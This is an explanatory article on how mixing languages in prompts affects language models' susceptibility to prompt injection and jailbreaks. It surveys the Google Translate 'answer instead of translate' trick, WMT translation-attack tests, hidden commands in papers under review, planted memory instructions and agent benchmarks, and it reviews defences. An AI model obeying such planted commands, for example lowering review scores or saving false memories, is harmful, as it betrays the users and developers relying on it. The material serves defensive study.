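# How Switching Languages in a Prompt Changes What Language Models Obey and Refuse

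## What does it mean for a model to follow an instruction rather than process a text?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. People use these models to translate, summarise, sort mail and search the web. In most of these tasks, the model receives an instruction and a text to apply it to, which may be in different languages. For example, a student in Seoul might paste in an English essay and ask about it in Korean, or a company might write its assistant's instructions in English while its customers write in Polish.

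Changing the language within a prompt, which is the whole text a model receives before it answers, can change what the model does. The model may answer a question it should have translated, as Google Translate has done, or comply with a harmful request that it refuses in English. These are two separate weaknesses, though people often discuss them as one. Telling them apart requires some background on how instructions reach a model.

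### One stream of text

The developer of a translation app might write a fixed instruction, such as "Translate the following text into French", and have the program paste each user's text after it. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) describes this as the typical way to build a language system on top of a model. A template holds the instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the program fills in the input, sends the completed prompt to the model and parses the response.

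The programmer Simon Willison tried this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. His template was a request to translate the user's text into French, but that text was itself a request to skip the French and put a sentence about a security hole into the language of an eighteenth-century pirate. GPT-3 returned only "Yer system be havin' a hole in the security". This is a reasonable response, because the prompt contains two requests and the later one explicitly cancels the earlier one. A human translator would know which words came from the employer because they arrived separately from the text to be translated, but the model receives both as one text.

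A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary gives each one a number. The word "translate" yields the same number or numbers whether the developer typed it or a stranger did. Chat systems add markers that label each stretch of text with a role, such as system, developer, user or tool, but these markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and they affect how the model treats the text only because of its training.

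OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, assigns authority to these roles. Quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs have none by default, and the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. OpenAI trains its models towards this intended behaviour, but says in the same document that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the spec.

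Older technologies had the same problem, and engineers solved it by separating commands from data. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Bruce Schneier (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control commands on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Phone companies moved the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field. Programmers now send the command and the field's contents separately, so the database engine never treats the contents as a command.

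*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this cure is not available for language models. A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can highlight the data or train the model to favour certain instructions, but David C thinks all such measures impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and that the problem may never go away completely.

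### Layers and hidden states

Whether a model has anywhere to represent the distinction between following an instruction and processing a text depends on what happens to a token inside it. The model first looks the token up in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of processing steps, called layers, then revises the list. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" after "river" come to differ from those for "bank" after "savings". The list for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

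A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It computes a change and adds it on:

new hidden state = old hidden state + the layer's contribution

The residual stream is the running sum that passes from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the model's embedding table, which has one row per token. The model is meant to execute instructions and process data, but a token gets the same vector in either case. Later layers must infer the difference from context, as well as their training allows.

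One small change to a model's design marks the tokens that belong to the data. The model takes the numbers of each data token's embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by a quarter turn, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). "Translate" in a document then has a different representation from "translate" in an instruction, from the first layer onward. The test used 9,160 pairs of an instruction and an input, with an unrelated instruction inserted into one part or the other. Models were scored on executing the inserted instruction when it was in the instruction part and ignoring it when it was in the data part. The rotation raised the score by between 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 (Mistral 7B) compared with models that had the ordinary design, special markers around the data and an explanation in the prompt.

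So David C's "inherently" is a little too strong, because the single channel is a property of the usual design, and designers can change it. The improvement is partial. The modification cut the success rate of attacks from 14.7 percent to 4.9 percent on one benchmark of commands planted in text, but only from 45 percent to 36 percent on another. The method also needs someone to declare in advance which tokens are data. An email program can do that, but a chat window in which one person types both the question and the essay cannot, and Zverev and colleagues leave that case aside.

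Role labels have surprisingly little effect in ordinary models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify a token's role from its hidden state, using identical text inside different labels so that only the label could make a difference. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text. Style outweighed the label, as the classifier still identified the passages that resembled a model's private reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85 percent.

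### Learning to obey and learning to refuse

After pre-training, the first stage of training, a model does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. It learns to follow instructions in the next stage, post-training, particularly through instruction tuning, in which developers train it on examples of requests with good responses. The set that Zverev and colleagues used has about 51,800 examples, each with a task, an input and a reference answer. Ordinary examples like these teach a model to carry out tasks but give it little practice at ignoring commands that appear in the input.

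Refusal training adds examples of requests the model should refuse. In the typical dataset that Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) assembled for *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, each harmful request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more probable relative to the answer. Such training produces a "refusal direction" in the model's hidden states, which is the average difference between the states for harmful requests and those for harmless ones.

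Both kinds of training have leaned heavily on English. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia et al., 2026) describes post-training as still "predominantly English-centric". *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) examined two of the largest open instruction-tuning datasets and found that one was 95 percent English and the other 99 percent. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found the gap between languages in safety research was growing. These figures describe public data. The leading companies keep most of their post-training data private, and it may be broader.

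A model that follows instructions and refuses requests in Latvian probably learned much of both behaviors from English examples, and the two may not carry over equally well.

### Whose orders, and which orders

In prompt injection, a model obeys text it was given to process as if it were an instruction, as the pirate translator did. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, with no direct access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

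A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and people used it for jailbreaks so often that he wrote a post on the difference (Willison, 2024). His test for prompt injection is whether someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Prompt injection is therefore, as he puts it elsewhere, an attack on applications that developers build on models, while a jailbreak targets the model's own safety training.

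The *Model Spec* gives a harmless example in which a developer asks a model whether a blog comment is spam, yes or no. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency called Pugcoin and tells any language model reading it that it is definitely not spam. The correct answer is yes. A model that answers no has followed the comment instead of judging it. Because answering no isn't harmful in itself, even a model with flawless refusal training could make this mistake repeatedly.

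In the other case, a user asks a library assistant for the full text of *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*. The request clearly comes from the user, and the developer has said that the assistant may print any book in full. The model should still decline and offer a summary, because neither the user nor the developer can override OpenAI's rule on copyright. A user who found a wording that produced the whole book would have bypassed a refusal without injecting anything. Changing the language should not help either, since under the same rules, disallowed content is still disallowed in another language.

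A model can fail by obeying instructions injected into text it was only meant to process, or by complying with a harmful request it should refuse. For injections, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, even if that is something harmless like answering a trivia question. For harmful requests, many report a compliance rate, the share of requests the model answers instead of refusing.

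Obeying a planted command and complying with a disallowed request are worth treating as separate failures, because a change of language could affect one and not the other. There is a reasonable case for combining them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces both to one root cause, a model following the wrong instruction. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between more trusted and less trusted messages, and the model got better at both resisting commands planted in tool outputs and refusing disallowed requests. But in the refusal test the safety rules were in the system message, so refusing meant ranking one written instruction above another. A model that refuses a request in an otherwise empty chat has no second instruction to rank, only its training. The two failures do overlap in places, since some jailbreaks disguise a user's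 message as a system message, and Ye and colleagues count those as injections.

### Ways of switching language

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one sentence, message or conversation. Multilingual people do it all the time, with each other and with chatbots. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, built a test of it from Korean-English prompts, among them this one:

> What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?

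The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The question form, the articles, the preposition and the word order are all English. Korean would put the object before the verb and would normally attach a particle to it. English is therefore the matrix language, which supplies the grammar, and Korean is the embedded language, which supplies words that fit into that grammar. English would still be the matrix language if more of the nouns were Korean, because the number of words from each language doesn't determine which one is the matrix.

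That switch happens within a sentence, but a prompt can also change language between the instruction and the content. Another of the test's prompts gives an English passage about sampling bias, followed by a question in Korean asking whether an AI wrote it. Here Korean is the instruction language, in which the user states the task, and English is the content language, the language of the text to work on. Oh and colleagues examined 335 real Korean-English conversations with chatbots and found that these two kinds of switch were the recurring patterns. The second kind matters most for prompt injection, because the language changes at the boundary between instruction and content. A model might use the change as a clue to that boundary, or might be misled by it when a planted command is in the user's language and the document around it is not.

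Switches between turns are easier to overlook. A user might plan a dinner in English and then ask for the shopping list in Polish. Each message is in one language, but the model receives the whole conversation every time it answers, so the prompt for the shopping list contains both languages.

Finally, a user may write the whole request in another language, such as a question in Swahili to an assistant whose developer wrote its instructions in English. The prompt as a whole then mixes languages, even though the user's message does not. Safety researchers have used this kind of switch a great deal, often with low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. A translated request differs from the English original in every token, and the model may also understand it less well, so a missing refusal could mean either that the safety training did not carry over or that the model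 did not recognise what the user was asking for. Replacing only two nouns in an English sentence with foreign ones leaves most of the original in place, so it is a different experiment even when the request is the same.

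## When does a translation system answer a text instead of translating it?

In February 2026, people noticed that Google Translate would sometimes answer a question as well as translate it. A Tumblr user called Argumate had posted the method, which was to type a question in Chinese and add a line of English underneath asking for the answer to appear in the translation. Google Translate translated the question and replaced the second line with an answer, such as "(Paris)" for a question about the capital of France. It should have left that line unchanged, since it was already in English.

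A question about Paris contains nothing to refuse, so the case shows prompt injection without a jailbreak. The mix of languages is also unusual, because the content is in Chinese but the planted command is in English, which is also the target language.

### What worked on Google Translate

*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the most detailed test. Its writer repeated Argumate's tests on 7 February, on a Windows computer with a connection routed through Chicago, and got the same results, except that the system refused to give an opinion about Google's founders. The writer then tried variations.

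| Variation | Did the system still answer? |
|---|---|
| Question in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French, translated into English | Yes |
| Round brackets, square brackets or nothing around the command | Yes |
| Translation from English into another language | No |
| Command in French, German or Japanese | No, it translated the command |
| Command on the same line as the question | No |
| Command reworded | No |

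A "yes" here means that the system sometimes answered the text instead of translating it. One question got an answer in about half of the attempts, and the post gives no counts for the others. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so a "no" based on a few tries is weak evidence that the attack never works.

In every case in the table where the command worked, English was both the language of the command and the target language. The table therefore doesn't show whether Google Translate obeys English in particular or whichever language it is translating into. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) also notes that the extra text in the examples is already in the target language. Such a line needs no translation, which might be part of the reason the model treats it differently. A French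 command in a translation from Chinese into French would help to separate the two explanations, but the post does not report that test.

The post's writer finds the result about rewording odd, and suggests that the successful phrase may happen to resemble the instructions Google used in training, or may just be lucky. Readers who tried the trick found that slightly more variation worked than the table suggests. One kept the opening words of the command but asked for the text to be rewritten at a set length, and the system turned a fragment about Bob and Mary into a short story about a walk in the park. Another typed a Chinese question followed directly by a French one asking what a donkey is, and got an English definition of a donkey. Rephrased algebra problems mostly failed, with the system returning the English command unchanged.

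Many people could not reproduce the trick. One reader still got an answer in Firefox on a desktop computer, but when the browser identified itself as a mobile one, Google Translate returned the command without answering it. Google was therefore probably running different translation systems for different visitors. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* reports that the problem affects only the new "Advanced" mode, not the older "Classic" mode. In *Google Translate PWNED*, Haines got an ordinary translation and had no Advanced mode to select, because Google had released it in only some regions.

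According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025. The specific Gemini model is not public. The system gives a model name when users ask, but language models are unreliable at identifying themselves.

Google had not commented publicly when Android Authority reported the story on 9 February. Its bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, excludes prompt injection. It is unclear whether the trick still works. The LessWrong test covers one day, one location and an unknown model that Google can replace at any time.

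Someone who types a command into their own translation box mostly misleads only themselves. A command planted in a web page is more worrying because it could distort the translation for every visitor, but the LessWrong writer did not test web pages, documents or the API. The Decoder reports a more serious result, in which a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, used the same technique to get instructions for making drugs and malware. In that case the system followed an injected command and also failed to refuse a harmful request, whereas it had refused to answer the question about Google's founders.

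The LessWrong post argues that the injection happens because a model has to understand a text to translate it, and a model that understands a command may carry it out. This can't be the whole explanation, because for years translation programs translated commands well without obeying them. Two researchers used one of these programs to build the first large test of the problem.

### The first large test

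Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, started from TruthfulQA, an existing set of 817 English questions for testing whether models answer truthfully. They translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian with mBART-50, a model that had been trained only to translate and so had no tendency to answer questions. They then removed the bad translations by hand.

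The attack was a sentence placed in front of each question, telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. The sentence was always in the same language as the question. The right response was to translate both the sentence and the question, so a German reader would see a German instruction not to translate, followed by a German question.

They gave these texts to six families of models: T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-3, InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat. They prompted the models to translate the texts, and in some runs they included one worked example. These models are all long out of date, so the results are best read as a record of how older models behaved.

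The output was hard to score because BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, can rate an answer above a good translation. BLEU counts how many short runs of words the output shares with a reference translation. One of the questions was which movies are still banned in Australia for being offensive. A good translation used "films" for "movies" and "offensiveness" for "being offensive", and scored 23. Another output was a statement that no movies are banned in Australia for being offensive. It failed completely because it answered the question instead of translating it, but it scored 39 because it repeats six words of the reference in order.

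Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore used a cruder test. Every reference translation ends with a question mark, so they counted the outputs that also did and called their share "accuracy". This catches most answers but misclassifies some other outputs. Without a worked example, Llama 2 tended to repeat English questions in English, which counts as a success. Some T5 models produced only blank space, and this counts as a failure even though they didn't answer the question.

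The table gives the average accuracy for German and French.

| Direction | No attack | With attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% | 27.5 points |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% | 24.5 points |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% | 19.2 points |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% | 19.4 points |

Sun and Miceli-Barone report that models of all the families and sizes they tested did worse when the source text was in English. They think a question is a "stronger distractor" in the language a model is best at, which was probably English for all these models. The result surprised them because more training data usually makes a model better at a task, and here it seemed to make the models worse.

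The last column complicates this, because the English texts already scored about 17 to 19 points lower without an attack, and the attack then lowered scores by roughly the same amount in both directions. If English commands were especially powerful, the drop should have been larger when translating from English. The figures suggest instead that a plain English question can lead a model to answer it, with or without a command to do so.

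Even that is uncertain, because translating into English and translating out of it are different tasks. A model that is weak in German may fail to write a German question for reasons unrelated to any tendency to answer the question instead of translating it. The averages also cover different sets of models, since the researchers tested T5 and FLAN-T5 only on translation out of English.

The results for model size are easier to interpret. Here is what InstructGPT models did when told in English to answer, and not translate, the question of why veins appear blue, in a prompt that called for German:

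- The smallest, with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered in English.
- The next, with 1.3 billion, ignored the command and translated only the question.
- The 6.7-billion model produced a garbled German question.
- The first 175-billion model answered in fluent German.
- Two later models of the same size translated the command and the question, as they should have.

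The smaller models probably resisted the attack because they were too weak to follow the command properly, not because they detected the trick. Larger models followed instructions better, which for a while made the attack more effective, but OpenAI's later models resisted it better than earlier models of the same size. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on computer code or on instructions caused the improvement. For the original Llama 2, a single example translation removed most of the problem.

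### Are specialised translators safer?

Later in 2024 the same two researchers ran a broader test. Miceli-Barone and Sun added their questions to that year's WMT translation task, a competition to which universities and companies submit translation systems. It covered 11 language pairs, nine of them from English. The systems fell into four groups:

- general-purpose language models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which received four worked translations in the prompt
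- language models that a team had fine-tuned for translation, meaning that it had trained them further on translated texts
- systems with other designs, including older kinds of translation network
- commercial online translators, with their names removed

A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. In the simplest attack, called "direct", the question again followed an instruction not to translate. GPT-4o mini labelled 46 percent of the general-purpose models' outputs as answers, compared with 26 percent for the fine-tuned language models and 14 percent for the online translators. Without an attack, the figure was 6 or 7 percent for every group.

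Training a model for translation seems to help. This fits the reports on Google Translate, where the weakness appeared in the mode built on a general-purpose family of models but not in the older one.

Systems within the same group differed widely, however. Among general-purpose models translating from English to Spanish, the judge found answers in 100 percent of Claude 3's outputs, 98 percent of Llama 3's and 81 percent of GPT-4's, but in only 4 percent of outputs from Aya 23 and 2 percent from NVIDIA's NeMo. Claude 3 also had the highest BLEU score of all the systems on the ordinary Spanish questions. Across all systems, better translators tended to resist the attack slightly more, but translation quality accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation.

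The target language also mattered, even with the same English input. Llama 3 answered the text instead of translating it 98 percent of the time when the target was Spanish, 87 percent for Russian and 14 percent for German. GPT-4's rate was 81 percent for Spanish and 20 percent for German. Miceli-Barone and Sun don't explain the difference. Conclusions drawn from a single language pair, like those of most people who played with Google Translate, may not hold for other pairs.

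The other attacks were designed to make the translation task look finished. The input contained a short text and its translation, followed by a new instruction to answer a question. Some versions added an example question with its answer, and some put everything into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

The judge's labels are much less trustworthy for these attacks. For the English-to-Russian outputs of ONLINE-B, a commercial translator, on the version with an example answer, the judge labeled 74 percent as answers and none as translations. Yet the outputs had an extremely high BLEU score of 85 against the reference translation, and every one was closer to the reference translation than to the reference answers. The judge probably labeled outputs as answers because the input contained an answer, so a faithful translation contained one too.

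Some of the failures look real. The judge counted only 9 percent of outputs as answers when CUNI-DS, a language model fine-tuned for translation into Russian, faced the direct attack. When the attack began with a finished translation, that figure rose to almost 100 percent. The comparison with the references partly supported this result, since only 44 percent of outputs were closer to the translation than to the answers. But 95 percent of the outputs still ended with a question mark, so CUNI-DS may have mangled many of the texts and answered few. Either way, a system that resists one wording of an attack can still fail on another.

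### Is an English command more powerful?

Two of the language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, did not involve English. For these, the researchers ran each attack once in the pair's source language and once in English. This is a much better test of whether English distracts models more, because the translation task stays the same and only the input language changes.

The next table shows the share of outputs under the direct attack that the judge labelled as answers, averaged over five general-purpose models and four online translators. The column headings follow the published results.

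| Systems and task | No attack | Attack in source language | Attack in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, Czech to Ukrainian | 12% | 56% | 15% |
| General-purpose, Japanese to Chinese | 33% | 52% | 49% |
| Online, Czech to Ukrainian | 18% | 28% | 21% |
| Online, Japanese to Chinese | 37% | 5% | 46% |

On these figures, general-purpose models were safer when the attack was in English, the opposite of what the earlier study led people to expect. The difference is largest for Czech to Ukrainian, where Llama 3 answered 84 percent of the time under the Czech attack and 4 percent under the English one. The question-mark test shows the same pattern. General-purpose models kept the question mark in 89 percent of outputs under the English attack and 50 percent under the Czech one. The corresponding figures for Japanese to Chinese were 83 and 60 percent.

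Online translators seem to show the reverse, with answers up by 17 points on average when the attack is in English, but there is little sign that they were really answering. All of the increase comes from Japanese-to-Chinese translation, where the judge also labelled 37 percent of outputs as answers when there was no attack. The online translators also kept the question mark in more than 98 percent of outputs, on average, in each of these conditions.

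A bigger problem is that the labels "English" and "source language" may be swapped in the published tables. The evidence comes from systems that nobody would expect to follow commands, such as CUNI-Transformer, a Czech-to-Ukrainian entry outside the language-model groups. On ordinary Czech questions, it wrote Ukrainian 99.9 percent of the time. According to the tables, it did so 0 percent of the time when the attack was in Czech and 100 percent of the time when it was in English. Adding one sentence to a Czech text should not make a Czech translator fail every time, especially if it succeeds every time on English.

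The same thing happens with MSLC, a Japanese-to-Chinese entry. Its output was in Chinese 94 percent of the time with no attack, 0 percent with the attack labelled Japanese and 77 percent with the attack labelled English.

Reversed labels would explain these results. They would also explain the strange 5 percent in the last row of the table, since the judge's trouble with Japanese texts would then appear in both columns where the input is Japanese. Llama 3's results fit too. In the separate English-to-Ukrainian task, where the attack was certainly in English, it answered 87 percent of the time, which is close to its 84 percent under the attack labelled Czech and far from its 4 percent under the attack labelled English.

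The paper's summary figures match its detailed tables, so any mix-up would have to have happened when the researchers sorted the outputs, before the subtraction. The dataset and evaluation code are public, so someone could check.

If the published labels are reversed, general-purpose models were far more likely to obey English than Czech, 56 percent against 15, which would be the best evidence yet that English text distracts them more. A reversal seems the more likely reading, but it is an inference from a few odd results, and the labels as published support the opposite conclusion.

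Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that English attacks hurt performance, particularly for the online translators. Their case rests mainly on the JSON attacks, where the online translators' overall score fell by 21 or 22 points when the attacks were in English. Most of the drop came from output in the wrong language, which became 61 to 65 points more common, while answers became only 1 to 3 points more common. A translator that leaves a text in the wrong language has failed, but it has not obeyed the attacker. This comparison also depends on the same doubtful labels.

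Some results hold whichever way the labels are assigned. The language of the attack made a very large difference to general-purpose models in the Czech-to-Ukrainian task and a smaller one in the Japanese-to-Chinese task. It made almost no difference to whether online translators kept the question. Of the four fine-tuned language models in both tasks, three kept the question mark at least about 98 percent of the time with attacks in either language. The fourth, IKUN-C, fell to 80 percent in one condition.

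Neither study tested the arrangement that made Google Translate answer a text instead of translating it. In the first, the command and the question were always in the same language. In the second, an English attack put the whole input in English, including the question, so a system expecting Czech would have received no Czech, rather than a Czech text with one line of English in it.

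## Do instructions hidden in documents work better in another language?

Anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can plant an instruction in it for an assistant to read. Because safety training and instruction tuning both rely heavily on English, writing that instruction in another language might make the attack more or less likely to work. Experiments have found both effects, partly because researchers have translated different parts of the prompt.

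Suppose an English email contains a hidden English command. An experimenter can change the language in three ways:

- **Translate only the command**, leaving a line of Chinese in an English email. This tests whether an attacker gains by switching language.
- **Translate only the email**, leaving an English command in a Nepali text, for example. This tests whether English attacks still work on people who read documents in other languages.
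- **Translate both**, so that the command matches the text around it. This tests whether a model resists commands less well in one language than in another.

The user's own request can change language as well, and in some studies it does.

### Translating only the command

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemini 2.0. They set up conversations in which a user had mentioned a passport number and the model then fetched an email containing a planted command. The attack succeeded if the model called a function that sent the number to the attacker. The researchers produced the commands in English with an automated search that tried and refined many wordings, then translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese.

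Translation made 74 percent of the commands less successful, especially those that had worked best in English. Some commands that had worked poorly in English improved, most of all in Chinese.

Much of this could have happened even if Gemini obeyed commands equally well in all five languages. The search had fitted the English wording to this particular model, and translation undoes that fit. The best commands could therefore drop the furthest, while those that barely worked could hardly get worse. Luck matters too, since a command that does unusually well in one test tends to do less well in the next, whatever the language. A fairer test would run the search again in Chinese, or rephrase the commands in English to measure how much of the drop comes from rewording alone. The larger gains in Chinese are harder to explain this way, because all four translations started from the same English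 commands. But Shi and colleagues present the test as a baseline and say they did not study other languages systematically.

A short, handwritten command does not depend on such a fit. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid one in each of 484 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. The command, in white text at the bottom of the first page, instructed a model acting as a reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. Llama 3 reviewed each paper without the command, then with it in English and in machine-translated Japanese, Chinese and Arabic.

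| Language of the command | Average change in score out of 10 | Papers with a harsher decision |
|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% |

The Arabic command had almost no effect. Even the 19.8 percent figure probably overstates its influence, because the average score barely changed and other papers got more lenient reviews. Adding any line of text might cause some changes like these, and the experiment didn't test a harmless line for comparison.

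Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because its training centred on English. But the one Arabic sentence they used was machine-translated, and the translation may have been poor. The sentence may also have been scrambled when software extracted it from the PDF, which often happens with Arabic because it runs from right to left and joins its letters. They do not report checking the translation or the extracted text.

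In another experiment, Arabic commands worked well on a different model. Search researchers now use language models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, planted an instruction in eight languages in such passages and compared the models' ratings with human ratings. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of cases in which the model overestimated a passage's relevance.

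| Planted instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the rates with nothing planted are 19 and 23 percent, which would not change the pattern.)

English was by far the most effective language against GPT-OSS. Against Qwen, Russian worked better than English, and Arabic worked nearly as well. An attacker who tested only GPT-OSS would therefore underestimate how well foreign-language commands work against Qwen.

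GPT-OSS may understand the other languages less well, but a second attack in the same study gives some reason to doubt that explanation. The researchers planted a translation of the search query, with no command. The Thai query raised GPT-OSS's false-positive rate from 22 to 30 percent, slightly more than the English query did, while the Thai command left the rate at 22 percent. So the model could apparently connect Thai words with the query but did not act on a Thai command. Recognising a topic takes less understanding than following a command, so this is only weak evidence that a model can understand a language without obeying commands in it.

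Vo and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to find and remove planted text before judging starts. With this defence, Qwen's false-positive rate for planted instructions was 28 to 30 percent in every language, including Russian. A model can therefore be good at spotting an instruction in another language when asked to look for one, but still follow it otherwise.

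Other defences may depend more on the language. Shi and colleagues describe a version of "spotlighting" that inserts a special token after every eight characters of untrusted text. They found that it works mainly by breaking up the words of a planted command. They expect it to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can represent a whole word, but they did not test this.

### Leaving the command in English

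The largest test of English commands in foreign-language documents is *Hidden in Memory*, a study of assistants that remember things about their users. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted instructions telling the assistant to save a false fact, such as that the user prefers a certain brand. The false memory can then influence later conversations that don't include the document. The study's injection rate is the share of documents that led the assistant to save a memory with the meaning the attacker intended.

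The multilingual test used 200 documents in 20 languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Burmese and Kirundi, with half of them in low-resource languages. The planted text stayed in English. The closest comparison is the study's 500 English documents that carried false preferences, beliefs or personal details.

The researchers used two attacks. In the optimised attack, a language model wrote instructions, criticised the ones that failed and revised them. The simpler attack, taken from earlier work, hid the false fact in an invented user review.

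| Model | Optimised, English documents | Optimised, other languages | Simple, English documents | Simple, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 62.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95.5% | 79.0% | 77.0% |

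The language of the document made little difference. With the optimised attack, the rates for five of the six models differed by less than two points. Kimi's rate was 7.5 points lower with foreign-language documents under the optimised attack but almost 11 points higher under the simple one, so there was no consistent direction. Under the optimised attack, the rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were too close to 100 percent to show an increase, while Claude's had plenty of room to increase but barely changed.

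The comparison is inexact because the foreign documents are not translations of the English ones. Nearly all the foreign documents are BBC articles, while the English set also includes court cases, computer code, patents and tweets. This difference could in principle hide an effect of language, although it would have to cancel that effect almost perfectly in several models. The results also pool all 20 languages, so an unusual result for one language, with only ten documents, would not show in the average.

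Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test with four prompt-based defences, which also performed much the same with foreign-language and English documents. A plain warning against saving memories from documents barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved the false memory 98 percent of the time with foreign-language documents and 97 percent with English ones. A warning refined by automated search brought both rates to zero. Wrapping the document in tags marking it as untrusted cut GPT-5.5's rate to 1 percent with foreign-language documents and 5 percent with English ones, but left DeepSeek's at about 80 percent in both. Gemini resisted the optimised attack completely under all four defences.

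The one large difference between foreign-language and English documents appeared when the researchers adapted the attack to get around the defences, partly by imitating the tags. Against GPT-5.4 with both a warning and tags, the adapted attack succeeded in 49.5 percent of foreign-language documents and 26.4 percent of English ones. Perhaps an English line after a Nepali article looks more like a message from the user, whose request was also in English. If so, the effect is not general, because GPT-5.5's rate was below 3 percent in both sets and DeepSeek's was slightly lower with foreign-language documents.

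### Translating everything, or only the user's request

When a hidden command is in the same language as the document, a model can't detect it by a change of language. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) tests this case with emails, tables, code and other material in English and Bangla. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 31.1 percent of the time in English and 26.0 percent in Bangla, averaged over seven models.

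The average combines models that differed in opposite directions. Two Qwen models and BLOOMZ were 2 to 4 points more vulnerable in Bangla. BanglaLLaMA, which was adapted for Bangla, was 15 points more vulnerable in English, so extra training in a language doesn't necessarily make a model most vulnerable in that language. Muhtadi and Tazwar machine-translated the Bangla commands and warn that this may have weakened them, so the true Bangla rates may be higher.

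*MAPS*, a benchmark for agents, seems to show a much larger risk outside English. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser or a file system. For *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 400 security tasks into 11 languages but kept the agent's tools and surroundings in English, because many companies work that way. With GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 32.7 percent of the time in English and 47.3 percent on average in the other languages. With Qwen-2, an older model, the gap was 8.8 points in the same direction.

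It is unclear how much of this concerns planted commands, because the tasks come from a benchmark that also covers poisoned memories and misuse of tools. It is also unclear whether the attacks were translated. Hofman and colleagues write that they left the benchmark's adversarial prompts unchanged, but later credit the attacks' success to direct translations of English jailbreaks. The test pairs a Japanese request with an English attack only if the attacks stayed in English. If they were translated, the request and the attack both changed language, and the result doesn't show the effect of mixing the two languages.

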